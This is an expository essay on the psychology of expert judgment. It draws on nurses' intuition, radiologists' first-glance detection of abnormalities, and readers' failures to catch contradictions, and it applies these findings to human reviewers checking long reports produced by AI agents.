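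Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training course. This suggests that experts can pass on at least some of their expectations once someone has put them into words. The simplest equivalent for a reviewer would be to list what a sound report should contain before she opens it. The list would be especially useful for checking an agent's trace, which shows the sources the agent opened but not those it never searched. The nurses' course supports this idea only indirectly, and the list would omit anything the reviewer didn't think of.

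### What experts' recollections can establish

Most of this evidence comes from the critical decision method, a way of interviewing experts about difficult incidents. The expert first gives a short account of what happened. The interviewer then works out a timeline with her, identifies the main judgments and the information available for each, and finally asks hypothetical questions. Interviewers ask experts which information they remember using rather than why they decided as they did, since people can't reliably know why.

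An expert can misremember that information too. After the nurse learned that the baby was infected, she may have remembered the mottled skin as more striking than it had seemed at the time. Klein and colleagues say they use the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate accounts of the incidents.

The choice of incidents is a more serious limitation, because people tell interviewers about events that turned out to matter. Suppose a nurse remembers ten babies with mottled skin who had an infection. Mottled skin was an excellent sign of infection if she saw only two healthy babies with it, but if she saw ninety, nine out of ten alarms based on mottled skin alone would have been false. The interviews don't show which was the case, so they don't provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

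A comparison group partly helps with this, because it can show whether experienced nurses mention different cues from newer ones. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) included five nurses with one to three years in neonatal intensive care and 14 with at least five years. But managers had nominated the experienced nurses as experts in assessing patients, and a nurse who often raises the alarm might gain that reputation without being especially accurate.

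Interviews are better for finding cues that nobody had thought to test, and for showing that a process can happen. To measure skill, researchers would have to ask nurses about every baby on the ward before the blood tests came back, then compare their judgments with the results. Neonatal infection is a good subject for such a study because the tests are an independent check on the nurses' judgments.

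### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions worked, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying intuitions that failed, starting with his own. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in each new one. When he and Klein wrote an article together, they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most.

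They set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs enough opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill improves her results over time.

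Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, because a building that is about to collapse probably shows signs of it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it, and in Tetlock's research, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly.

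Simple formulas also match or beat some kinds of expert judgment. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which people and mechanical rules made the same predictions. The rules did better in 63 studies and the people in 8, with no difference in 65. People did worse partly because they are inconsistent. Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients from their scores on a personality test, then built a statistical model of how each clinician used the scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because each model applied the same policy every time.

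These results are mainly about prediction, where the answer may be unknowable, as with the future of a stock. When a reviewer checks a report, an error such as a wrong price is already there. There is often a regularity to find, but reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed, so the second condition is more likely to be the problem. A reviewer who passes several invented quotations and is never told may come to trust that kind of quotation.

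Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer might make a milder version of this mistake. If she closely checks only reports with clumsy wording, she will probably find some errors, because most long reports contain a few, and she may conclude that clumsy wording is a good sign of error. She would need to check some well-written reports just as closely to learn whether it is.

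People can also be expert in only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors may judge hard figures such as unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. People have trouble telling where their own expertise ends, partly because their confidence tends to depend on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. A long report whose sections all repeat one weak source could therefore be very convincing.

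Kahneman and Klein think experts can be good at recognising when a situation doesn't fit any familiar pattern, but are less optimistic about people's ability to judge whether their own intuitions are sound. So if an experienced reviewer has learned from similar material, her feeling that a passage is odd may be a good reason to check it, but not having that feeling is a poor reason to approve it.

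Both men endorse the premortem, which people can use without waiting for the feeling to arise. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down reasons why. The method relies on a finding that people produce more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. A reviewer could similarly assume that an agent's report contains a serious error and look for where it would be. She would probably catch more errors this way, but also raise more false alarms.

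## How radiologists use a first glance to guide search

Radiologists sometimes feel that an X-ray looks bad as soon as it appears, before they can point to anything wrong with it. The experienced nurse had a similar feeling when she walked past the incubator, but researchers couldn't repeat that moment to study it. With X-rays, they can show the same image to many radiologists for a fifth of a second, count what they detect, and track their eyes to see where they look next.

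### Comparing the whole image with a normal one

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so radiologists have to move their eyes to inspect different parts of an image. Peripheral vision covers the rest less sharply. Nodine and Kundel proposed that experts use peripheral vision to form a global impression of the whole image in a fraction of a second, before any detailed search.

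In this global-focal model, as Sheridan and Reingold describe it, the radiologist compares the image with her schema of a normal one and notices where it deviates. She then examines one of these places with the fovea and decides whether it is an abnormality. Afterwards her attention returns to the whole image, where another deviation may stand out, and she repeats the cycle until she has enough evidence for a diagnosis.

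On a chest X-ray, a radiologist expects ribs, heart and blood vessels in their usual places. A small pale spot where no vessel should be may catch her attention while she is looking at the other lung. The spot is an expectancy violation like those in the last section, but it also shows her where to look. A student without this schema of a normal chest would have to search the film piece by piece.

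Other models describe the search differently. In Swensson's two-stage model, the quick comparison happens only once and picks out suspicious features for closer evaluation. Kundel and colleagues later proposed that global and detailed processing run at the same time, so new deviations can stand out partway through a search. Drew and colleagues also assumed two parallel processes, but in their model one registers overall properties of the image without identifying any object. These differences matter when an experiment separates the first glance from the rest of the search.

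### Detecting abnormalities in a fifth of a second

Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes to an abnormality, but they still detected about 70% of the abnormalities. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) gives their sensitivity as a d′ of 1, which implies that they also wrongly flagged about 32% of the normal films. Radiologists can therefore get a lot of information from a fifth of a second, but not enough for a hospital to rely on. In another experiment, experts detected some nodules (small rounded spots that may be tumours) 15 degrees away from where they were looking, or about 16 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

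Mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, give similar results. In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance after a quarter of a second, while people without their training could not. In experiments that show mammograms for a quarter or half a second, d′ is typically about 1.

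Bilalić and colleagues tested whether this ability depends on the arrangement of the whole image. They showed 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students chest X-rays, half of them upside down. The students were guessing throughout. The radiologists did better than chance even with upside-down films shown for 200 milliseconds, but did better with upright ones. At 500 milliseconds, their d′ for upright films rose to about 1.5, while their performance on upside-down films did not improve.

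In a second experiment, a red star marked a spot for one second before each film appeared, and the participants said only whether there was a nodule at that spot. Turning the film upside down now made no difference. The radiologists outscored the students by about 0.6 in d′, compared with about 1 when they judged the whole film. So radiologists seem to have learned both what a nodule looks like and how a whole chest X-ray looks, and inverting the film seems to disrupt only their knowledge of the whole X-ray. The comparison is imperfect because the first experiment also used larger and more varied abnormalities, such as pneumonia. Because the students were guessing, it is also unclear whether inversion would have harmed less experienced readers who could do the task.

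When radiologists can look freely, their eyes often go to a cancer almost immediately. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Kundel's group in which radiologists looked at two thirds of the cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, put the figure at 57% for breast cancers and 33% for lung cancers. A second leaves time for only a few eye movements, so the radiologists can't have found these cancers by searching the image systematically. They may have looked at places where cancers often grow, as Sheridan and Reingold acknowledge for efficient searches in general, but that alone would not let anyone tell an abnormal film from a normal one in a fifth of a second.

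Radiologists were also less accurate when researchers divided a film into six sections and showed them one at a time instead of showing the whole image. In ordinary viewing, experts look directly at only 15 to 20% of an image on average. In one comparison, experts found 71% of lesions within 25 seconds, while novices needed 40 seconds to find 46%. Experts reported many lesions early and then slowed down, which would fit a quick look at the whole image followed by a slower search. It would also happen if some lesions were more obvious than others.

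### What the first glance leaves out

The global-focal model requires the first impression to include a location, because otherwise it could not guide the eyes. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists a mammogram for half a second, then asked them to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The radiologists could tell that something was wrong, but even in the condition with the best results, they marked the right place only 21% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

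Other researchers dispute this. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists located abnormalities better than chance after both 250 milliseconds and one second. The researchers argue that earlier studies could have missed this ability, partly because the result depends on how precisely a reader has to mark the spot. A reader may also guess correctly that an image is abnormal, in which case she can't locate the abnormality. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* adds indirect evidence that nodules shown for 200 milliseconds draw radiologists' attention to their location, even when the nodules are irrelevant to the task. A glance therefore probably gives some information about location, at least for some lesions, but that information is much less dependable than the sense that the image is abnormal.

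Radiologists are much more accurate when they have more time to view an image. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* (Park, Azer and colleagues, 2023) cites a rise in d′ from just over 1 after a brief look at a mammogram to more than 2 with free viewing. With a neutral threshold, this would halve both misses and false alarms, from about 31% to 16%.

Park and colleagues tested what extra viewing time adds by showing 40 mammograms to 13 people who read medical images professionally and 13 with little or no experience. Each person rated a mammogram after seeing it for half a second, then rated it again after a second look of 2.5 seconds. The researchers fitted the ratings with a model that separates a graded impression of the whole image, measured by d′, from the chance that a reader finds the lesion outright and so reports it even with a very strict threshold.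 After half a second, the experienced group's advantage was mostly in the graded impression. The second look mainly helped them find more lesions and hardly strengthened the graded impression. However, the participants didn't mark where the lesions were, so this separation is inferred from the shape of the ROC curves.

A first glance is less useful for finding subtle abnormalities. When images are shown briefly, radiologists detect inconspicuous nodules less often, and their accuracy falls the further the nodule is from where they are looking. When they can look freely, their eyes also take longer to reach subtle lesions.

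The skill also doesn't carry over to searching in general. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the character Waldo in a crowded picture, spotting the word NINA hidden in a drawing, or remembering ordinary scenes and objects. Even within radiology, expertise with chest X-rays doesn't directly transfer to mammograms. Similarly, chess experts had a wider visual span only for positions from real games.

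### A glance followed by a narrow search

If the first glance guides the search, radiologists should search better after a glance than without one. Litchfield and Donovan tested this by showing experts and novices a medical image for 250 milliseconds, or a meaningless pattern in its place. The participants then searched the image for an abnormality through a small round window that followed their gaze and hid everything else, so they could not see the whole image at once while searching. The window had a radius of 2.5 degrees, or a width of about five centimetres at a normal viewing distance.

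The preview did not improve accuracy for either group, and in some cases accuracy was worse than after the meaningless pattern. When all the images were chest X-rays, experts needed slightly fewer eye movements after a preview, but the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when chest, brain and bone images were mixed.

Sheridan and Reingold replied that this result counts against only some versions of the theory. If radiologists use global information throughout the search, the window may have removed most of its benefit. They might need the surroundings to judge whether a suspicious spot is a nodule or a blood vessel that looks like one. In an earlier study, experts said they had compared parts of an image, but their eyes had not moved back and forth between them, so they may have used peripheral vision. Litchfield and Donovan themselves suggested that the preview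 drew attention to harmless features that resembled abnormalities. The window would have made these harder to rule out.

The reply is plausible, but accepting it means dropping the simple prediction that a glance is useful by itself. The result is harder to explain with Swensson's model, which has a single filter at the start, than with models in which global processing continues. Bilalić and colleagues found that another 300 milliseconds helped radiologists with upright films, which would fit a global impression that they keep updating. Park and colleagues' finding that the graded impression levelled off seems to count against continued updating, though an impression can keep guiding a search without growing stronger.

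Sheridan and Reingold suggest testing this more directly by measuring radiologists' visual span with the window method that Reingold and colleagues used on chess players. If radiologists use the surroundings during a search, they should need a larger window than novices to work at their usual speed, but only with medical images.

### Signs of cancer in healthy tissue

Evans and colleagues also found that radiologists could sometimes tell that a woman had cancer in one breast from a half-second view of the other, which had no visible abnormality. The radiologists' d′ was 0.59 for these images and above 1 for images of the breast with the cancer. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 0.59 means flagging about 62% of the women with cancer and 38% of those without. The global-focal model doesn't easily explain this result, because the radiologists had no visible abnormality to look at.

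The researchers ruled out some obvious explanations. Radiologists still did better than chance when the two breasts in a pair came from different women, so they were not relying only on asymmetry. Dense breast tissue is another risk factor, but other radiologists' density ratings were almost unrelated to the abnormality ratings. Removing fine detail from the images reduced d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, which suggests that the signal is in the fine texture of the tissue.

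To test whether the signal of cancer is spread throughout the breast, Evans and colleagues showed radiologists small patches that contained no lesion, each covering about an eighth of a breast. The radiologists could barely tell patches from women with cancer from patches from healthy women, with a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40. If eight patches gave independent evidence of equal strength, their combined d′ would be √8 times that of a single patch, or about 0.9 to 1.1. The d′ for the whole opposite breast was only 0.59, which suggests that the patches contain some of the same information.

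Radiologists also detected a signal in mammograms taken before the cancer was diagnosed. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier images that had passed as normal, including some in which no sign of cancer was visible even in hindsight. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, unlimited viewing time did not hide this kind of signal or strengthen it much, and untrained people could not detect it even with the extra time. The parallel model of Drew and colleagues fits these results better than the global-focal model because it allows a person to register an image's overall texture without finding an object in it.

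A single reader's first impression is too unreliable to depend on. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers rate 160 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, then repeat the task about seven weeks later. Of these images, 40 showed cancer, 40 were normal, and 80 were earlier images from women who later developed cancer. Half of the earlier images had a visible sign of cancer. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for cancers in the first round, 0.60 for earlier images with a visible sign and 0.54 for those without one, where 0.5 is guessing.

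The readers agreed with each other at only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the typical reader agreed with her own earlier ratings at 0.52. But when the researchers averaged all 39 ratings of each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.96. The images therefore contain a stable signal that any one reader picks up only some of the time.

A strong first impression was more informative than a weak one. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 had cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 rated least suspicious, 5 had cancer and 4 were normal, about the same as in a random sample of 20. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists should not ignore a strong sense of abnormality, but should keep searching when they don't have one. Kahneman and Klein took a similar view of intuition in general. But a quarter of the images in this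 set contained cancer. Cancer is much rarer in routine screening, so most of the images that give a strong first impression there would be normal.

### Scrolling through a CT scan

A CT scan shows the body as a stack of cross-sections, which a radiologist scrolls through on a screen. A chest scan can contain 1,000 images. According to Williams and Drew, a lung nodule between 4 and 10 millimetres across takes up 0.01% or less of the volume and appears on only a few images. The nodule is off the screen for most of the search, so a first glance could not reveal it.

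Drew and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched stacks of cross-sectional lung images for nodules, and found two strategies. "Scanners" looked around one cross-section before moving slowly to the next. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly up and down, then did the same for another part. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules. Scrolling may help because a blood vessel continues from one image to the next, while a nodule suddenly appears and then vanishes, a change drillers can notice without moving their eyes.

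But drillers may have done better because of practice rather than drilling. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that they read about 45 chest scans a week, while scanners read about 20. The study was too small to separate the effects of strategy and practice. Drillers were no more accurate than scanners with scans of the abdomen and pelvis.

Experts tend to make longer jumps with their eyes than novices on single images such as ordinary X-rays, but they sometimes make shorter ones on CT scans. Bertram, Helle and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception*, showed abdominal CT scans of about 600 images as videos, at 7, 14 or 28 images a second, to 7 radiologists, 9 radiographers (who check the quality of scans but don't make diagnoses) and 22 psychology students. The radiologists made shorter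 jumps than the other two groups, although the researchers had expected longer ones. Their jumps were even shorter when a scan contained enlarged lymph nodes, which are hard to tell from normal ones, and they found more of these nodes than the other groups did. For more obvious abnormalities such as liver cysts, they did no better than the radiographers but needed fewer looks. The participants could not pause or scroll back, so radiologists may behave differently in their normal work.

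Peripheral vision probably still helps with CT. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, cited in *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, radiologists' gaze covered only 26% of the lung tissue but reached about 75% of the nodules. Radiologists generally get more hits and fewer false alarms with image stacks than with single images, though stacks take much longer to read. But in a comparison of three-dimensional breast images with single slices, readers found masses equally well in both and found tiny calcium deposits better in the single slices. These deposits are hard to see with peripheral vision, and readers look directly at less of each image when they have a whole stack to get through.

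Radiologists can miss even a striking deviation from the normal. When Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest CT, 83% of radiologists who were looking for lung cancer missed it. If radiologists noticed every deviation from a normal lung, they should have seen the gorilla. What they notice seems to depend on what they are looking for as well as on what is normal.

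Readers of a long document see only a small part of it at a time, so reviewing one is more like reading a CT scan than a single X-ray. But while scrolling through a scan can make an abnormality flicker in and out of view, scrolling through text doesn't make errors stand out in this way.

### Three ways to miss an abnormality

A radiologist may fail to report a nodule because she never looked at it, looked at it without recognising it, or recognised it as suspicious and then dismissed it. Kundel and colleagues called these search, recognition and decision errors, and used eye tracking to tell them apart. They counted a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came close to the nodule. If her gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, they counted a recognition error when it stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it stayed longer.

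About 30% of the missed nodules on chest X-rays were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. If a radiologist missed 20 nodules in these proportions, she would not have looked directly at six of them, would have looked at five but barely noticed them, and would have looked at nine and dismissed them. Covering the film more thoroughly could help her with only the first six. Lowering her threshold might help her catch some of the nine she dismissed, but it would also raise more false alarms. To catch the five she barely noticed, she would need to get better at recognising nodules.

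The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors vary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that researchers have traditionally considered the three kinds about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Williams and Drew report that decision errors were a relatively small share of misses in chest CT. Scanners made more search errors than drillers, who made more recognition errors. When radiologists viewed the colon as a flight through a three-dimensional model, they looked at nearly every growth they missed, and most of the misses were recognition errors.

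The boundary between recognition and decision errors is somewhat arbitrary, because eye-tracking records don't show what a radiologist was thinking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit on viewing time will put some misses in the wrong category. Experts also spend less time on each nodule than trainees do, which by itself makes more of their misses count as recognition errors. Cain and colleagues analysed thousands of trials of a laboratory search task and arrived at a limit about a quarter as long as the usual one. They found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. Their data better fitted the idea that people gather evidence for as long as they look at something and sometimes move on before they have enough.

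Search errors are easier to identify, but with a CT scan they include two kinds of failure. A radiologist may overlook a nodule that is on the screen, or she may never display the images that contain it. Software could use her scrolling to check whether she displayed every image, but not whether she looked at the right part of each one.

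## How experts keep track of long documents

Suppose an agent's report on a survey gives the number of participants as 412 on page 3 and 421 on page 37. Both numbers are ordinary for a survey, so neither page looks wrong on its own. A reviewer could inspect each page closely and still miss the error. To detect it, she has to remember the first number when she reads the second, perhaps an hour and several hundred facts later. Short-term memory can't hold the number that long, so it has to be in long-term memory, and something on page 37 has to remind her of it.

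### Using long-term memory as a workspace

In 1995, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled people can use part of their long-term memory almost as if it were short-term memory. In their theory of long-term working memory, people store what they have just worked out in long-term memory and keep in short-term memory only the cues for finding it again. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson treat reading as such a skill, but hold that experts have this extra memory only in their own field.

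The theory grew out of Chase and Ericsson's work with the man who learned to repeat 82 digits. He used a retrieval structure, a stable set of cues organised before the material arrives. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, gives the method of loci as an example. A person imagines each item on a list at one of a fixed series of places, such as the rooms of a house, and later revisits the places in her mind to recall the items. If the items come as fast as one per second, the structure works for only one type of material, so practice with digits doesn't help with letters. Delaney (2018) explains that, on this view, long-term memory is unreliable only when a person lacks cues that single out the memory she wants.

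People can also store new information by attaching it to what they already know. Readers depend heavily on this because they have no set of places in memory prepared for a report they have never seen. They have to build the structure from the text as they read. Bellissens and Denhière (2004), in *Retrieval Structure Construction During Reading*, investigated whether readers use the text's outline of main ideas to do this. The number of participants, 412, might then be stored under "who took part", which belongs under "how the survey was done".

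### What happens when someone interrupts a reader

Psychologists have tested readers' memory with distracting tasks, as they did with chess players. In the 1980s, Glanzer and colleagues interrupted people with arithmetic or unrelated sentences while they read. The readers took about 400 milliseconds longer to read the next sentence, but answered questions about the passage as well as people who read without interruption. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that a reader can stop for over 30 seconds without losing comprehension. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma later found the same, except when they made people read very fast, which probably left too little time to store the text.

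But Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) point out in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension* that readers could answer each of these questions from a single line. They gave 24 students passages from an American university entrance test and asked questions that required connecting ideas across paragraphs, such as what the theme was. In half of the passages, the students had to solve maths problems for 15 seconds between paragraphs. On average, they answered 10.8 of 16 questions correctly without interruptions and 9.0 with them. In a second experiment, interruptions again lowered scores on such questions, but had practically no effect when students only had to say whether a text had made a particular claim. In a third, interruptions did not lower scores when students saw a blank screen for 15 seconds before each one.

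Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that the interruptions had made the stored text harder to retrieve, and that readers have to restore their access to it when they resume. The effect of the blank screen seems to support Foroughi and colleagues' view that readers need the time to finish connecting ideas. But well-connected ideas may also be easier to retrieve later, so the result doesn't rule out Delaney and Ericsson's explanation. On either account, a reviewer who answers a message in the middle of a report may remember each fact she has read and still miss a connection between two of them, such as a contradiction.

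### Is the theory specific enough?

Gobet argues in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (2000) that the theory is too vague to evaluate. It relies on schemas and patterns without defining either, and it uses the term "retrieval structure" for structures with very different properties. An expert at memorizing digits takes months to build a structure and then uses it for every list, while a reader builds a new one for each text within seconds and finds it harder to use as they read on.

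The theory also leaves open how long it takes to store a cue, whether cues fade, and whether people choose what to store. Gobet raised these questions about chess, but they matter just as much for a report. Without answers, one can't calculate the chance that readers can still retrieve 412 when they reach page 37.

Gobet thought the chess evidence contradicted some of the predictions he could derive from Ericsson and Kintsch's theory. They had proposed that masters use a retrieval structure with a place for each of the 64 squares, which should let masters store any arrangement of pieces if they have enough time. But masters recall no more than about 70% of a random board after studying it for a minute. In an experiment by Saariluoma, masters listened to 30 moves and then said where the pieces stood. They recalled over 90% of the position if the moves were random but legal, and only about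 20% if some of the moves could be illegal. Familiar patterns seem to explain these results better than a place for every square.

Ericsson and Kintsch (2000), in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*, answered that their general framework covers many kinds of expertise, so it is hard to compare with a computer model of memory for chess positions. According to Gobet's reply, *Retrieval structures and schemata* (2000), they also clarified that they had excluded studies of expert memory unless superior memory defined the expertise. Gobet welcomed the clarification but objected that they still had not said what a schema is.

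A framework can be useful without exact predictions, and both sides agreed that experts store information in long-term memory faster than the original chunking theory allowed. But Gobet accepts general-purpose retrieval structures only where people deliberately try to improve their memory, as the digit experts did and as waiters do when they memorise orders. Someone who reviews reports has probably never practised remembering the figures in them, so the framework probably applies less to reviewers.

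### How a new sentence brings back an old one

Readers remember what a text describes better than its exact words. Richter and Singer (2017) explain that readers combine the sentences with their own knowledge as they read to build a situation model, a representation of the events and circumstances in the text. If a story says that a woman left her umbrella on the train and walked home in the rain, most readers will infer that she got wet. Readers have to update the model when later sentences change the situation.

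They also check each sentence before they add it. Psychologists call this validation, and *Validation in Reading Comprehension* describes it as immediate and routine, requiring no deliberate strategy. Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, distinguish checking against background knowledge from checking against the preceding text. The number 421 fits a reader's background knowledge, because surveys of that size are common. The reader would notice that it conflicts with page 3 only if page 3 came to mind.

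The words and ideas in a new sentence act as cues that can bring back earlier content without the reader deciding to search her memory. Richter and Rapp write that readers routinely detect inconsistencies, provided that the relevant information comes back to them. In a 1993 experiment, Albrecht and O'Brien had people read about a woman called Mary, who was a vegetarian in one version and loved junk food in another. Several sentences later, Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries. People read this sentence more slowly if the story had described her as a vegetarian. Both Mary and the food were cues to her diet, which was an important part of the situation model.

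Readers may slow down at a wrong sentence without noticing that it is wrong. In the experiments reported in *Text validation*, readers also slowed down at inconsistencies, but other readers who had to judge whether the same kind of sentence was consistent with the text overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately whether the original sentence had been consistent or inconsistent. They had apparently stored the facts but failed to use them. Similarly, a reviewer could pass over 421 and still answer correctly if a colleague asked her how many people page 3 had mentioned.

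### Contradictions that readers miss

Some people miss a contradiction because they forget one of the statements before they can compare it with the other. In Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many readers failed to notice contradictions within brief paragraphs. When later asked to recall the text, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others remembered both but had explained the conflict away.

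Otero and Kintsch simulated this with a model in which statements that fit together strengthen each other and contradictory ones weaken each other. If a reader is very sure of her interpretation or of a prior belief, that belief suppresses the conflicting statement. Prior knowledge helps a reader notice that a vegetarian's cheeseburger is wrong, but it can also help her explain a conflict away. A reviewer who knows that surveys usually lose a few people might assume that nine of them dropped out between page 3 and page 37, even though the later number, 421, is the larger one.

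Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, showed that readers can miss a contradiction even when they are looking for one. They told 94 students that some texts contained contradictions, explained two examples in a practice text, and let everyone reread as much as they liked. Each contradiction was between the last two sentences of a text. In one, polls showed frequent changes in which candidates people preferred, and the next sentence explained why opinions were so stable. The students wrote down any contradictions they found and rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but rated her understanding 3 or 4.

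Half of the students read only the final paragraph, while the others read two introductory paragraphs first. The researchers also varied the grammar of the contradictory statement, presenting its content either as already known ("this stability in the opinions") or as new ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Text | How the last sentence presented the claim | Missed | Missed, with high confidence |
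|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As known | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As known | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 62% | 51% |

The students' false alarms suggest that longer texts did not make them more reluctant to report contradictions. They reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 15% of the consistent one-paragraph texts and 19% of the consistent three-paragraph ones. Combining these rates with the share of contradictions they caught gives d′, a measure of how well they could tell a contradictory ending from a consistent one. Adding two ordinary paragraphs of introduction halved d′, from about 1.8 to about 0.9.

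Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of grammar by how readers handle known and new information. When a sentence refers to something as known, readers look for the earlier statement about it and may notice a conflict. When a sentence presents something as new, they simply add it to what they already have. On this account, an error should be easier to catch in "the 421 participants" than in "the survey had 421 participants". But Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, raise the possibility that readers check a claim less well when a sentence takes it for granted. That would make the error harder to catch in "the 421 participants", so grammar is not yet a reliable guide to where a reviewer should look.

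### Distance

The contradictory sentences in Glenberg and colleagues' main experiment were always adjacent, so distance between them doesn't explain why readers did worse with longer texts. The researchers suggest that earlier paragraphs give readers more ideas to connect a new statement to, and some of those connections don't reveal the conflict. In two preliminary studies, they used a 1,600-word text about visual perception, in which a late sentence contradicted something readers could infer from earlier passages. In the first study 92% of readers were confident that they understood the late passage, and in the second 95% were, yet nobody in the second study mentioned the contradiction when interviewed afterwards. Distance may not be the only reason readers missed it, because they also had to make the inference themselves, and many said they hadn't understood the earlier passages.

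Albrecht and O'Brien's readers reacted to Mary's cheeseburger even though several sentences separated it from the detail it contradicted, so distance alone doesn't prevent detection. Distance probably makes detection harder by adding competing material. If fifty sentences between page 3 and page 37 mention participants, the word "participants" is a poor cue to any one of them. These experiments used texts of a few pages at most, so we can't extend their results to a 34-page gap with any precision.

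### Why readers feel they have understood

Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar word or a reference to something they can't find, rather than actively measuring their understanding. This takes little effort and is usually reasonable. But a contradiction that the reader doesn't notice gives her no such signal, so she stays as confident as if the text had been sound.

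*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) defines calibration as the relationship between people's confidence in their knowledge and the knowledge they can demonstrate. The students in Glenberg and colleagues' paper seem to have been poorly calibrated. They rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they caught the contradiction and 68% of the cases where they missed it. The comparison is rough, since a student who found a contradiction may have rated her understanding low because the text made no sense. Still, a reviewer's feeling that a long report is coherent is weak evidence that its numbers agree.

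### People who cross-check for a living

The readers in Glenberg's and Foroughi's experiments were students taking part for course credit. Auditors compare figures across a company's accounts, lawyers check that a contract uses terms consistently, and technical editors look for this kind of mismatch between pages. These professionals may do much better than students, so the experiments are very weak evidence about them and give no basis for estimating how often an experienced auditor would catch the change from 412 to 421.

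Some indirect evidence from medicine counts against the idea that experts remember more. In several studies that Gobet cites, medical experts recalled less about a patient's case than people with an intermediate level of training. He lists three possible reasons. Experts may study the case for less time because they reach a conclusion sooner, they may concentrate on its general features, or they may not be in the habit of memorising the patient's record because they are used to having it at hand.

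These results do not show that the experts were worse at diagnosis. But Adelson's expert programmers also remembered fewer of a program's steps than novices did, so an experienced reviewer may be less likely than a trainee to notice a changed digit. A good test would give experienced reviewers and trainees long reports, some with planted pairs of conflicting figures and some with no conflicts. Some pairs would be one page apart and others thirty. Half of each group could use a search function, so that researchers could distinguish better memory from a better method of checking.

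### Catching the change from 412 to 421

To catch the error from memory, the reviewer first has to remember the exact figure on page 3 and connect it to the survey's participants. Her situation model helps little, because it represents a survey of about four hundred people and both numbers fit that description. If page 37 had mentioned 42 participants, or had described the survey as a few interviews, her model would have changed and she would have had a better chance of noticing the error.

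She could remember the figure more reliably by giving it a meaning. The digit experts used running times, so one of them might have remembered 412 as a mile in 4 minutes 12 seconds. But she would have to do this for every figure that might matter later, because she has no reason on page 3 to single this one out.

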